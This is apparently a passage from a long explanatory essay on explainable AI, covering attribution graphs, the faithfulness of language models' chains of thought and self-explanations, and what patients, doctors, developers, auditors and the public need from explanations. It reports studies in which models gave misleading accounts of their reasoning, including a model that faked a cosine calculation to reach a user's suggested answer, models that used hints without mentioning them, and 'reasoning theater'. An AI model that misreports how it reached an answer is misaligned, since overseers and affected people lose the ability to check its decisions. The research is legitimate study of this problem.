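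Arithmetic is the best case for a more general understanding. Ameisen and colleagues studied the connections among features over all 10,000 sums and found most of them interpretable. Someone who follows this work understands part of how the model adds small numbers in general, which is closer to objectual understanding. Outside such narrow areas, the researchers found most of the general connections hard to understand. Some strong connections link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice.

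The researchers' phrase "satisfying insight" also deserves some caution, because people who feel they understand a system are often wrong. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by naming and grouping features before they measured the effects of their interventions. But these experiments test whether a graph fits the model, not what a reader has learned from the graph. Testing that would require a simulation test with people who had studied the graphs.

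One team's understanding also doesn't pass automatically to anyone else. If the lender used a language model and a team spent two hours tracing why it refused Ana's loan, she would still depend on the lender to reduce the graph to a sentence or two and to choose what to include. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the software for models whose weights are public. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organizations. Both let more specialists check the claims, but a loan applicant would need training to use the tools.

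A complete account may be too much for specialists to grasp as well. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the mechanisms faithfully. Naming each of the 30 million features, at one minute per feature, would take a person 250 years of eight-hour days, working 250 days a year, and that person would still have to learn how the features interact. Other AI systems could do much of the naming, although Ameisen and colleagues, who started with automatic labels, generally found human ones more reliable. Even perfect labels would leave people with a list too long to grasp, like the engineer's list of weights.

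### What makes a mechanistic explanation good?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the explanations the field seeks. These should concern the model itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. Ideally, they should also compress the observations into a form that people can understand.

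Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they intend to do. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model's behaviour can work with a coarser description than someone who has to guarantee its performance. The purpose affects how much detail a description needs, but not whether it is true. For example, labelling a group of features "Texas" may be good enough for changing the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, but too coarse for predicting what the same features will do when the model is asked about Texan law.

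The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) distinguishes explanatory virtues, which are reliable signs that an explanation is true, from explanatory values, which are whatever researchers happen to prize. It argues that the field should bring its values into line with the virtues. The distinction applies to attribution graphs. A diagram with five boxes is pleasant to read, partly because researchers left out what they considered boring. The diagram's correct prediction about Sacramento is a much better reason to believe it than its readability.

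### How much the field should aim for

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. The size of the graphs supports their pessimism about a full account. But understanding comes in degrees, and the claim that the work has provided no insight is hard to reconcile with the experiments on Dallas and on spiders. Before those experiments, nobody could say confidently whether the models took the intermediate steps.

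Some researchers have become more modest. In the newsletter version of their article, Hendrycks and Hiscott write that Google DeepMind deprioritized mechanistic interpretability as a whole in March 2025. In the version on the AI Frontiers website, they write only that its researchers deprioritized sparse autoencoders. The narrower claim fits better with the fact that Google DeepMind researchers took part in the later work on attribution graphs that Neuronpedia published. There was good reason to doubt sparse autoencoders in particular, since other researchers had found that they performed poorly at practical tasks such as classifying inputs and steering a model's behaviour.

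One modest alternative is to guess what a model is doing and test the guess with simpler tools. Lindsey and colleagues accept that this can work, but they think finding the right guess is often the hardest part and will get harder as models improve. They compare their work to biology, where researchers learned a great deal from the microscope long before they had a general theory of the cell. They regard their current method as temporary and expect to replace it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the field's survey of its unsolved problems, has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

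Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends a more ambitious goal. In an April 2025 essay, he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also expects interpretability to help scientists learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences well using patterns people can't follow. Even this goal requires only a scan that rarely misses a problem. Nobody would have to grasp a complete description of the model, just as a radiologist can find a tumour without an account of every cell.

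Current methods are far from that standard. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault. Her method would reveal such a fault one time in four and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues say their own method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety.

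Gurnee and colleagues offer some evidence that later tools can do better. In a model trained to write malicious code, the Jacobian lens picked up words such as "secretly" and "trick". But the fault was deliberate, and we can't tell from one such success how often the lens would miss an unintended one.

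## Do the reasons a language model gives show how it reached its answer?

Tracing one answer through a language model can take a trained researcher an hour or two, and most attempts don't produce a satisfying account. Asking the model for its reasons takes seconds, and anyone can read the reply and ask follow-up questions, but it is hard to know whether the reply is true.

Suppose the lender replaces its tiny network with a language model. Given Ana's application, the model first writes out its steps, called a chain of thought, such as subtracting her debt of 20 from her income of 35. It then recommends refusing her. When a loan officer asks why, it writes that her income is too low for her debt. This reply is a self-explanation, which Afroogh and colleagues define as an explanation a language model produces about its own output. The network's layers compute every word of the chain of thought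 and the self-explanation, and the officer wants to know how that computation led to the refusal.

The chain of thought can affect the recommendation, because a language model processes its earlier words each time it writes a new one. The self-explanation is written after the recommendation, so it has no effect on it. Either text may be plausible, meaning it sounds reasonable to the reader, without being faithful. If the model would have refused anyone with Ana's postcode, a sensible remark about her debt wouldn't reveal this to the officer.

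### A correct method that the model didn't use

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

This is the method schools teach, and it works for any two whole numbers. But the trace of this sum showed the two parallel paths described earlier. The rough path estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. If "near 92" means from 88 to 97, only 95 fits both results. In the schoolbook method, the tens column depends on the units column, because the carried 1 raises the sum of 3 and 5 from 8 to 9. The researchers found no such carrying step in the model.

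The researchers traced how the model reached its answer both when given only a sum and in the conversation where they asked for its method. They found the same parts at work both times, so the model had not switched to carrying when it claimed to have carried. Their tracing method misses some of the computation, so it can't rule out a carrying step. However, suppressing parts of the last-digit path changed the answer, which is good evidence that the model used that path.

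*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggests why the two accounts differ. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, which describe carrying. It has to learn to do the arithmetic without such guidance, and develops its own method. This process doesn't ensure that the explanation matches the method, so the explanation can be false without any attempt to deceive.

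The model's reply justifies the answer very well, since anyone who follows the steps can see that 95 is right. Its only fault is that it misstates what caused the answer. People make similar mistakes about themselves. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) describes experiments reported by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people gave plausible but false reasons for preferring one item to another.

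### Hints that go unmentioned

Nobody can trace how a model reaches every answer, so researchers usually test whether its explanations are faithful by changing the input and comparing the answers. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and ask the question with and without it. If the model chooses B only when the hint is included, the hint influenced its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

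In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues used planted cues of this kind to test chains of thought. Models at that time wrote out their steps because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether these models mention the hints they use. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not, with faithfulness rates as low as 25 per cent for some types of hint.

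More recent measurements show that it matters whether people read a model's chain of thought or the answer users see. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the two and found a very large difference in three models.

| Model | Chains of thought that acknowledged the hint | Visible answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

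Someone who read only the answers would almost never have learned about the hint. *Lie to Me* describes this as suppression, but the figures alone don't establish that, because a short answer leaves out most of what came before it. Either way, if the lender sends Ana the final answer without the chain of thought, she may never see the only text that mentions what influenced the decision.

These percentages also depend on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. *Lie to Me* used two automatic classifiers. Overall faithfulness was 69.7 per cent according to one, a language model acting as judge, and 82.6 per cent according to the other. For sycophancy hints, which encourage the model to agree with someone, the two results differed by 43 percentage points. Acknowledgement is hard to classify because a model can mention a hint and still misdescribe its effect. For example,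 it might write that the professor favours B, then claim to have reached B independently.

Anthropic's researchers traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning didn't match how it reached its answer. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't do directly, and the prompt included the user's own answer, 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the trace showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written steps changed to lead to the new one. When the problem instead required the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the square root of 64, and it reached the right result whatever answer the user suggested. The same model can therefore write a faithful chain of thought for one problem and an unfaithful one for another, and both look equally competent.

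Findings about hints may not generalize to other influences. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints, but by only 2 points on more general questions. Hint tests may also stop working as models improve. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note that newer models follow hints less often, leaving researchers fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores hints will pass the test even if its explanations are no more faithful than before.

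### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues concluded in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a model's written reasoning is not an explanation of its answer. The readable steps look like a record of how the model reached the answer, but the text can omit what determined it and include steps that played no part. The hint experiments are examples of the first fault, and the cosine problem is an example of the second. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a further problem, which other researchers call "reasoning theater". Those researchers examined activations and found that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep writing steps as if they were still undecided.

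The main reply is that a chain of thought is informative when the model can't do the task without it. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next word. To multiply two long numbers, for instance, it may have to write down partial results and read them back. Those results are part of the computation, so someone who reads them sees some of what produced the answer.

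This reply is persuasive for hard problems, but Ana's application is easy. A capable model could subtract 20 from 35 and compare the result with 40 without writing anything, so the steps it writes may make no difference to its answer. As models improve, they can do more without writing it down. Even a step the model needs may not show why the model took it. If a remark in the file made the model look for grounds to refuse Ana, its subtraction could be necessary and correct without revealing the remark's influence.

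The loan officer can test a written step by changing it. In Ana's case, the officer could replace the difference of 15 with 45 in the chain of thought and let the model continue from there. If the model approves the loan, it was using the number. If it still refuses, the number probably didn't matter, or the model recalculated it from the application. The officer has to repeat the test for each step, and it can't reveal an influence that isn't in the text.

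Barez and colleagues are therefore right that nobody should assume a model's chain of thought is an explanation. The chain of thought can still be evidence about how the model works, and researchers can measure how good that evidence is.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

One measure is counterfactual simulatability, used earlier to test what people learn from explanations of small models. If a language model's explanation reveals what its answer was based on, a reader should be better at predicting its answers to related questions. Suppose Ana's lender used a language model, and the explanation for her refusal was the gap between her income and her debt. The officer should then expect a different answer for someone with a much larger gap.

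Mayne and colleagues tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a short profile, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained its answer. Five other language models acted as predictors. They saw the question, the answer and a second profile from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They predicted the first model's answer to the second profile, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

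NSG = (A<sub>with</sub> − A<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>without</sub>)

where A is the share of correct predictions. If predictors got 70 of 100 answers right without explanations and 79 with them, the gain would be 9 out of a possible 30, or 0.3.

Explanations improved the predictions for every model, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues came to the same conclusion when they replaced the explanations with chains of thought. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6 per cent of the possible improvement, and Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor would have reached only 77.8 per cent.

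Despite the average gains, between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, which its stated principle would have ruled out. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas of this kind, with an average gain of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes.

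When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the second profile differed in education or occupation, but no more likely if it differed in race, sex or age. These results don't support the suspicion that models hide their use of race or sex. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models had difficulty describing how they used the most relevant features. This is plausible for the questions the researchers tested, where models had no obvious reason to conceal anything.

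Since the predictors were language models, the results don't show how much a person would learn. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included human participants in a similar test, with 50 questions and seven altered versions of each. Mayne and colleagues describe the paper's findings as positive.

A high score also doesn't show that an explanation describes the model's computation. Anyone who believed Claude's account of carrying the 1 would predict its sums perfectly as long as it added correctly, because carrying gives the same totals as the method Claude actually uses. A failed prediction is more informative, as when GPT-5.2's decision to swerve showed that its stated principle couldn't have been its whole reason.

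### Mistakes in real conversations

When a prompt is a profile with a few named features, the model has obvious reasons to cite for its answer. The causes of its behaviour in ordinary use are more varied. To look for these causes, Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent flag unexpected responses to real users' prompts. The agent then ran 5 to 15 experiments on each response, editing the prompt and recording how often the behaviour recurred.

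In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a function that picks a random number. The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the values "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

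Karvonen and colleagues tried to teach models to explain such behaviour themselves, using the agent's explanations as examples. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently claimed that specific changes to the prompt would alter their behaviour, and were often wrong. In reasoning models, the agent found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

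These results are less encouraging than those of Mayne and colleagues, probably because the tasks are so different. When an explanation mentions a patient's age, a predictor can focus on that feature. But a model that misreads code because of a variable's name would have to detect its own mistake before it could report the cause.

Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe the network's activations in words or as features, but none improved its predictions. The descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. The researchers excluded tools that alter the network because using them would have come close to running the experiment itself.

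### Can a model look inward?

If a self-explanation helps prediction, the model may be introspecting, meaning that it has access to information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. Or any sensible explanation of the answer might have helped just as much.

Mayne and colleagues compared these possibilities by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with another model's. They take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage is consistent but small. In every family, the other model's explanations provided at least 88 per cent of the benefit, although that model had no information about the first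 except its answer to one question.

In a stricter comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the results of experiments about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with results about Llama's. If a model could look inward, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but the two did equally well. Karvonen and colleagues describe earlier results of this kind as mixed, and their own come from two fairly small models.

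The two findings are compatible because the outsider in the first experiment had seen one answer, while the outsider in the second had studied many. A model may have some information about its general habits, such as giving a lot of weight to age, and another model can learn these habits from enough examples. This information would be a form of self-knowledge, and it would explain the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. But it wouldn't let the model observe the computation behind its latest answer, which is what Ana's loan officer is asking about.

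### When explanations and successes come apart

A language model may also explain why something outside it works, such as a change to a computer program. People tend to take a good explanation as a sign that whoever gave it knows what to do. Chacón Sartori tested this assumption in two technical tasks, in which a language model repeatedly looked at measurements, proposed a cause, and chose an action.

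In the first task, the model tried to make programs run faster by choosing instructions for the compiler, the software that turns code into a form the processor can run. It had only indirect measurements of what was happening in the processor. In the second, it adjusted a neural network's training settings and had direct measurements of how the training was going. An explanation counted as grounded if it correctly predicted how the measurements would change.

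| | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that were grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

If both percentages in each row cover the same attempts, then at least 31 per cent of attempts at speeding up programs succeeded with an ungrounded explanation. In one run, a change meant to reduce how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory made the program slightly faster. The rate of these failures hardly moved, so something else must have caused the improvement. In the other task, at least 30 per cent of attempts failed despite a grounded explanation. At one point, the model correctly identified a change of training method as the cause of instability, but its remedy did not work, and the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

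Chacón Sartori argues that the difference depends on how much the model can observe. When it can observe little, it relies on rules of thumb from its training data, which often work for reasons it misidentifies. When it can observe more, it can diagnose the problem, but the diagnosis isn't enough to determine which remedy will work. He presents this as a candidate explanation because the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the number of possible actions, which was 12 in the first and 24 in the second.

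A simpler explanation is that problems in training a network are easier to diagnose and harder to fix. Chacón Sartori replies that greater difficulty should have lowered both scores, but this only addresses problems that are harder in both respects. Problems that are easier to diagnose and harder to fix would produce the pattern he found. His measure of grounding is also imperfect, because a measurement can coincidentally change as predicted. He estimates that the individual percentages could be off by 10 to 15 points.

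These problems affect his theory more than his basic finding that a model can choose well but explain badly, or the reverse. The explanations all followed the same format, from observation to hypothesis to action, so a reader couldn't have told the successes from the failures by their form. An engineer would have to check the proposed cause and the result of the action separately.

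## Who needs reasons, and who needs to know how the system works?

An explanation that satisfies an engineer who is using a language model's diagnosis to speed up a slow program might be useless to Ana, who wants a loan. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, call people's interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands regarding AI systems "desiderata", and treat explanation as a means of satisfying them.

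An explanation can't directly satisfy everything people want from an AI system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on XAI in the construction industry, reports that Langer and colleagues distinguish a substantial and an epistemic facet of each desideratum. If a patient wants a fair diagnostic model, the substantial facet is whether the model is fair, and the epistemic facet is whether she can find out. An explanation doesn't make an unfair model fairer, but it may help someone notice the unfairness.

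Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, the patient's temperature and a few other measurements. The network gives a patient called Clara a probability of 4 per cent, and her doctor sends her home. Clara, her doctor, the network's developer, an auditor and the public all have questions about the network, and they need different answers.

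### What, why, how and where

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) sorts such questions with a scheme that David Marr devised for cognitive science. What-questions are about which outputs the system gives for which inputs. Why-questions are about what in the world makes those outputs appropriate. How-questions are about the steps between input and output, and where-questions are about the hardware that carries out those steps.

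What-questions and why-questions are easy to confuse. The hospital's model computes a function f from pixel values and a temperature to a number such as 0.04. Answering a why-question requires showing that f tracks f′, a regularity outside the model that connects the state of people's lungs and their fevers with infection. Zednik illustrates a failure with a well-known, probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photos showed all the friendly tanks in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network gave the right answers by distinguishing the weather rather than the tanks.

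Zednik assigns what-questions to the people who enter data, such as a nurse who needs to know whether the model takes temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. How-questions and where-questions come mainly from developers. Everyone else mostly asks why, and Zednik says they need to look at the model's surroundings rather than inside it. If he is right, most people can get the explanations they need without learning how the model works.

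*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar distinction using two terms from software engineering. Verification checks that developers have built a system correctly, and validation checks that they have built the right system. Developers and theorists tend to care more about verification, while users and "ethicists", a group that includes lawyers, policymakers and critics, tend to care more about validation. Preece and colleagues admit that this risks overgeneralizing. Their users include both Clara and her doctor, who have to do quite different things with an explanation.

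### The patient and the doctor

Clara asks why the hospital sent her home. Ana wanted to change her details so that the lender's model would approve her, but Clara gains nothing by changing the model's output. A hot drink before the nurse took her temperature might have raised the reading and got her admitted, but it wouldn't have made the diagnosis any more accurate. She needs to be able to spot a mistake and ask someone to look again.

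If the hospital tells Clara that her X-ray was clear and her temperature normal, she can reply that she had taken paracetamol, which lowers a fever, two hours earlier. A reason for one decision is enough for her to reply like this, if it is faithful and mentions facts she can check. She doesn't need to know how the model treats other patients. Zednik thinks European data protection law may entitle people like her to such reasons, but not to an account of how the model calculates.

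Some people can do more with a reason than others. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop that the Partnership on AI, a research organization, held for 33 developers, designers, legal experts and policymakers. Participants discussed software that screens applications for rented flats. They expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use its explanations to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would keep getting rejected. The software was hypothetical, and Bhatt and colleagues say that researchers would need to work with the communities concerned to test this prediction.

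Clara's doctor must decide whether to act on the 4 per cent, and she must be able to overrule the model when it is wrong. Knowing the reason for this output helps her once Clara mentions the paracetamol, but other patients will not volunteer the crucial fact. A workshop participant from healthcare said that clinicians need to know how a model works and how it can fail before they feel comfortable vetoing it. Participants also wanted clinicians to see how confident a model is, particularly about rare diseases.

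A failure mode is a pattern across many patients. For example, the hospital's model might miss pneumonia in people whose weakened immune systems produce little fever. The doctor therefore needs some understanding of the model as a whole, but this understanding can be functional, meaning that she has to know where the model goes wrong but not which layer is responsible.

### The developer and the auditor

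The developer asks how the model produced the 4 per cent because she has to repair the model. Suppose it lowers its estimate for any X-ray from the fixed scanner in the radiology department. It learned this because staff had used portable scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds. An explanation of Clara's output might give the developer a first clue, as LIME's explanations did with the snow behind the wolves. To remove the fault without causing new ones, she also has to find out how the network represents the scanner and what else depends on that representation.

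Zednik's example of a successful answer to a how-question is a study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures. They found the units responsible for trees and switched them off. The trees disappeared from the network's pictures of churches, and the quality of the pictures did not decline.

Developers also receive explanations more often than anyone else. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from roughly 30 organizations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to find out why their models performed badly. The other 30 or so described how organizations used explanations. Most explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them to check models before release. Of the study's eight examples, five served engineers, and the others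 served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people the models made predictions about.

Organizations gave several reasons for this. Explanations often disagreed with experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious correlation. Some explanations took too long to compute, and others could have revealed private data. Many organizations also had no clear idea what they wanted an explanation for. One research scientist said that senior managers strongly promoted explainability, and in some organizations it became a formality.

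None of the interviewees reported deploying a global method, although developers are responsible for the whole model. Engineers can build a general picture of the model from many local explanations, but the interviews don't show whether that picture was accurate. Most of the organizations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI. The interviews also took place before large language models became widespread, so practice may now be different.

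An auditor who must approve the model or demand changes asks whether its errors fall unfairly on some patients. Suppose it misses pneumonia in 5 of every 100 men who have it and 15 of every 100 women who have it. The hospital could give each of those 15 women a true and sensible reason, such as a clear X-ray, without revealing the difference. A single explanation is enough only if it exposes something the rules forbid outright, such as the use of a patient's ethnicity. The auditor needs the model's outputs and the correct diagnoses for many patients to find the wider pattern. She may not need an explanation until she asks what caused the difference.

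Bank auditors can also use explanations to check whether a model is stable. Fiddler Labs, which took part in the study, interviewed data scientists in finance, who wanted to make small changes to a model's inputs and watch the outputs. An unexpectedly large jump in the output can be a sign that the model is unstable.

### The public

A member of the public asks whether the hospital should use the model at all. She must be able to vote, object or hold someone responsible, and knowing the reason for Clara's result doesn't help her much with any of these.

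Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, put a question of this kind to 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half considered the Austrian employment algorithm, and half a wristband that detects falls and monitors the health of older people. The participants included job-seekers, job counsellors, retired people, care workers and a doctor. Each questioned a researcher for 15 minutes, then for another 15 using a list of questions from AI developers and designers. They then voted on whether to adopt the system.

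The participants asked 388 questions:

| Subject | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| The system's specifications, such as its features, errors and limits | 187 |
| Its use in practice | 89 |
| Its context, such as the intention behind it and who is responsible | 69 |
| Its data | 43 |

The first figure overstates people's spontaneous interest in technical matters, because many of those questions came up only after participants had seen the list. But most questions about which features a system considered came before participants saw the list, and 28 of those 31 questions concerned the employment algorithm. Only six questions asked how a system would handle a particular case. Affected people may still want reasons for individual decisions, since the participants were voting on a system that had not made any decision about them. A job-seeker with a low score might ask mainly about their own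 case.

People who thought a system was risky tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. One counsellor asked whether she could still get to know job-seekers over several conversations. A feature attribution could not answer her question, because it was about the employment agency as well as the algorithm. Five of the 11 people who voted on the algorithm supported it, compared with 11 of 12 for the wristband.

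The answers increased nine participants' confidence in their decision. Most reported understanding the system as well as before, and six reported understanding it less well. Some of those six may have learned enough to notice what they didn't know, but Schmude and colleagues relied on self-ratings and did not test understanding. Other participants wanted to rely on someone else's judgement, and one began by asking how the researcher would have voted.

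For the hospital's model, the needs of the five groups are as follows.

| Who | Question | What they must be able to do | Is a reason for one decision enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why did you send me home? | Spot a mistake and ask for a review | Usually, if it is faithful and she can check it |
| Doctor | Should I act on this output? | Overrule the model when it is wrong | No, she also needs to know when it tends to fail |
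| Developer | How did the model reach this output? | Repair the model | No, though it may provide a first clue |
| Auditor | Do the errors fall unfairly on some patients? | Approve the model or demand changes | Only if it exposes a forbidden practice |
| Public | Should the hospital use this model? | Vote, object or hold someone responsible | No, they need to know its purpose, record and safeguards |

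### Explanation as a means to an end

A person's role doesn't fully determine what she needs. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a loan applicant interested in machine learning. She may want to know both why the bank refused her and how its model works internally. Buchholz therefore describes an explanation in terms of a topic (what to explain), a stakeholder (to whom), a goal (for what purpose) and an instrument (by what method).

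The topic and stakeholder together define an epistemic end, meaning an improvement in what somebody believes or understands. According to Buchholz, people ought to adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers that end. Achieving the end can serve a further goal. For Clara, the topic is her own result, the goal is to correct any mistake, and a suitable instrument is a short list of the measurements that mattered. For her doctor, the topic is the model's pattern of errors, so a table of error rates for different kinds of patient would be more suitable.

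Two methods that Buchholz discusses show why the topic of an explanation matters. One generates sentences saying that a bird is a Western Grebe because it has a long white neck and a red eye, and the other that a self-driving car is moving forward because its lane is clear. Both give users explanations in ordinary language, but their inventors had different topics in mind. The sentences about birds relate the picture to the label, while those about driving are meant to report the internal state of the car's network.

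This scheme helps in deciding what to ask of an explanation, but it doesn't show whether an instrument works. Buchholz matches LIME with people who operate a system or act on its outputs because its inventors designed it for users. Experiments on whether it helps them have had mixed results. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) argues that the field's technical focus often neglects what stakeholders want to achieve. When it does, developers haven't settled what the experiments should measure.

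Boge says in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that Buchholz mostly describes the proximate aims of XAI and that we should also ask about its ultimate aims. He takes the distinction from the biologist Ernst Mayr's account of why a warbler migrated one August night. A drop in temperature was among the proximate causes, and the lack of food in winter was among the ultimate ones.

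In Boge's medical example, a conference audience was asked to imagine needing surgery for cancer. They could choose a human surgeon with a 15 per cent risk of death or a robot with a 2 per cent risk, but nobody knew how the robot worked and they could not ask questions about it. All but one chose the human. Boge concludes that in medicine the immediate aim of XAI may be to make a model transparent, but the ultimate aim is to save lives by using the most reliable methods with patients' consent.

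Boge finds a different ultimate aim in hiring, which is to establish who is accountable. Suppose a company's system ranks a Black woman last because of her race and sex. If an explanation reveals this to the manager and he still accepts the ranking, he becomes responsible for the decision. In science, Boge argues, the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomenon researchers are studying, such as how proteins fold, rather than the model they use to study it.

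Boge claims that ultimate aims vary with the context in which people use a system, not with the individual stakeholder. In the hospital example, they seem to vary with both. Clara and the auditor are asking about the same model there, but Clara wants to get well and the auditor wants to know who is accountable for missed cases.

### When reliability may be enough

If the ultimate aim is something other than explanation, there may be a better way to achieve it. Buchholz reports an argument by the philosopher Maya Krishnan that notions such as interpretability and transparency lack precise definitions and hide people's real goals, such as safety and non-discrimination. Her argument applies well to the auditor's case. The auditor can test directly for unequal treatment by comparing how often the model misses pneumonia in men and in women, without looking inside the model.

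Boge describes a related view held by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, that extensive testing, cross-validation (repeated tests on data held back from training) and robustness analysis may justify belief in a model's results even if the model remains opaque. Alex John London, a bioethicist, also holds that demonstrated reliability can be enough. Doctors, for instance, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In their workshop report, Bhatt and colleagues likewise suggest that people may not need explanations from a consistently accurate model.

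This is convincing for some users. The nurse who enters Clara's temperature needs clear instructions and a model that works. A doctor may also save more lives by following a thoroughly tested model than by questioning each of its outputs, as long as her patients resemble those in the tests.

But a reliable model can become unreliable when conditions change. A cruder model might diagnose pneumonia whenever an X-ray comes from a portable scanner. Suppose the hospital tests it on 1,000 patients. Of the 200 with portable scans, 180 have pneumonia, as do 40 of the other 800. The model is right about 180 + 760 = 940 patients, or 94 per cent. The hospital then starts using portable scanners for every patient, so the model diagnoses pneumonia in all of them. If 220 in every 1,000 patients still have pneumonia, the model is now right 22 per cent of the time.

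More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this fault, however many patients they included. A robustness test would have revealed it if someone had thought to vary the scanner. A developer who knew what the model relied on could have predicted the failure before the hospital bought the new equipment. Defenders of the reliability view can answer that routine monitoring would soon detect such a large drop, but some patients would already have received the wrong diagnosis, and smaller drops are harder to notice. Explanations can also make monitoring more useful. One organization in the Fiddler Labs interviews could calculate how far each feature was drifting from its values in the training data, but also wanted to know which of them had a large effect on the model.

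Boge cites two philosophical versions of this reply. Duede argues that we may need to know whether a model obeys certain principles before we can estimate its reliability, and Scorzato argues that the uncertainty of a model's predictions is harder to assess when the model is less interpretable. Both arguments give specialists a reason to study the model, but neither shows that Clara or her nurse has to.

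A reliability figure also gives a person affected by a decision nothing to contest. Buchholz describes a woman, Anne, who believes she didn't get a loan because her salary was too low, when in fact her application contained two transposed digits. Suppose she earns 82,000 and the form says 28,000. The lender could truthfully tell her that its model is right 94 per cent of the time, and she would have no way of knowing that she was among the other 6 per cent. If the lender told her that a salary of 28,000 was too low, she would see the mistake at once.

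## What explanation of an automated decision does the law require?

A loan applicant can correct a misread salary only if the lender tells her which figure it used. Some laws require companies to give reasons to the people their decisions affect, and others require them to help a system's operators understand it. Both duties need a moral basis because they cost companies money and may expose their secrets.

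### The moral case for a right to explanation

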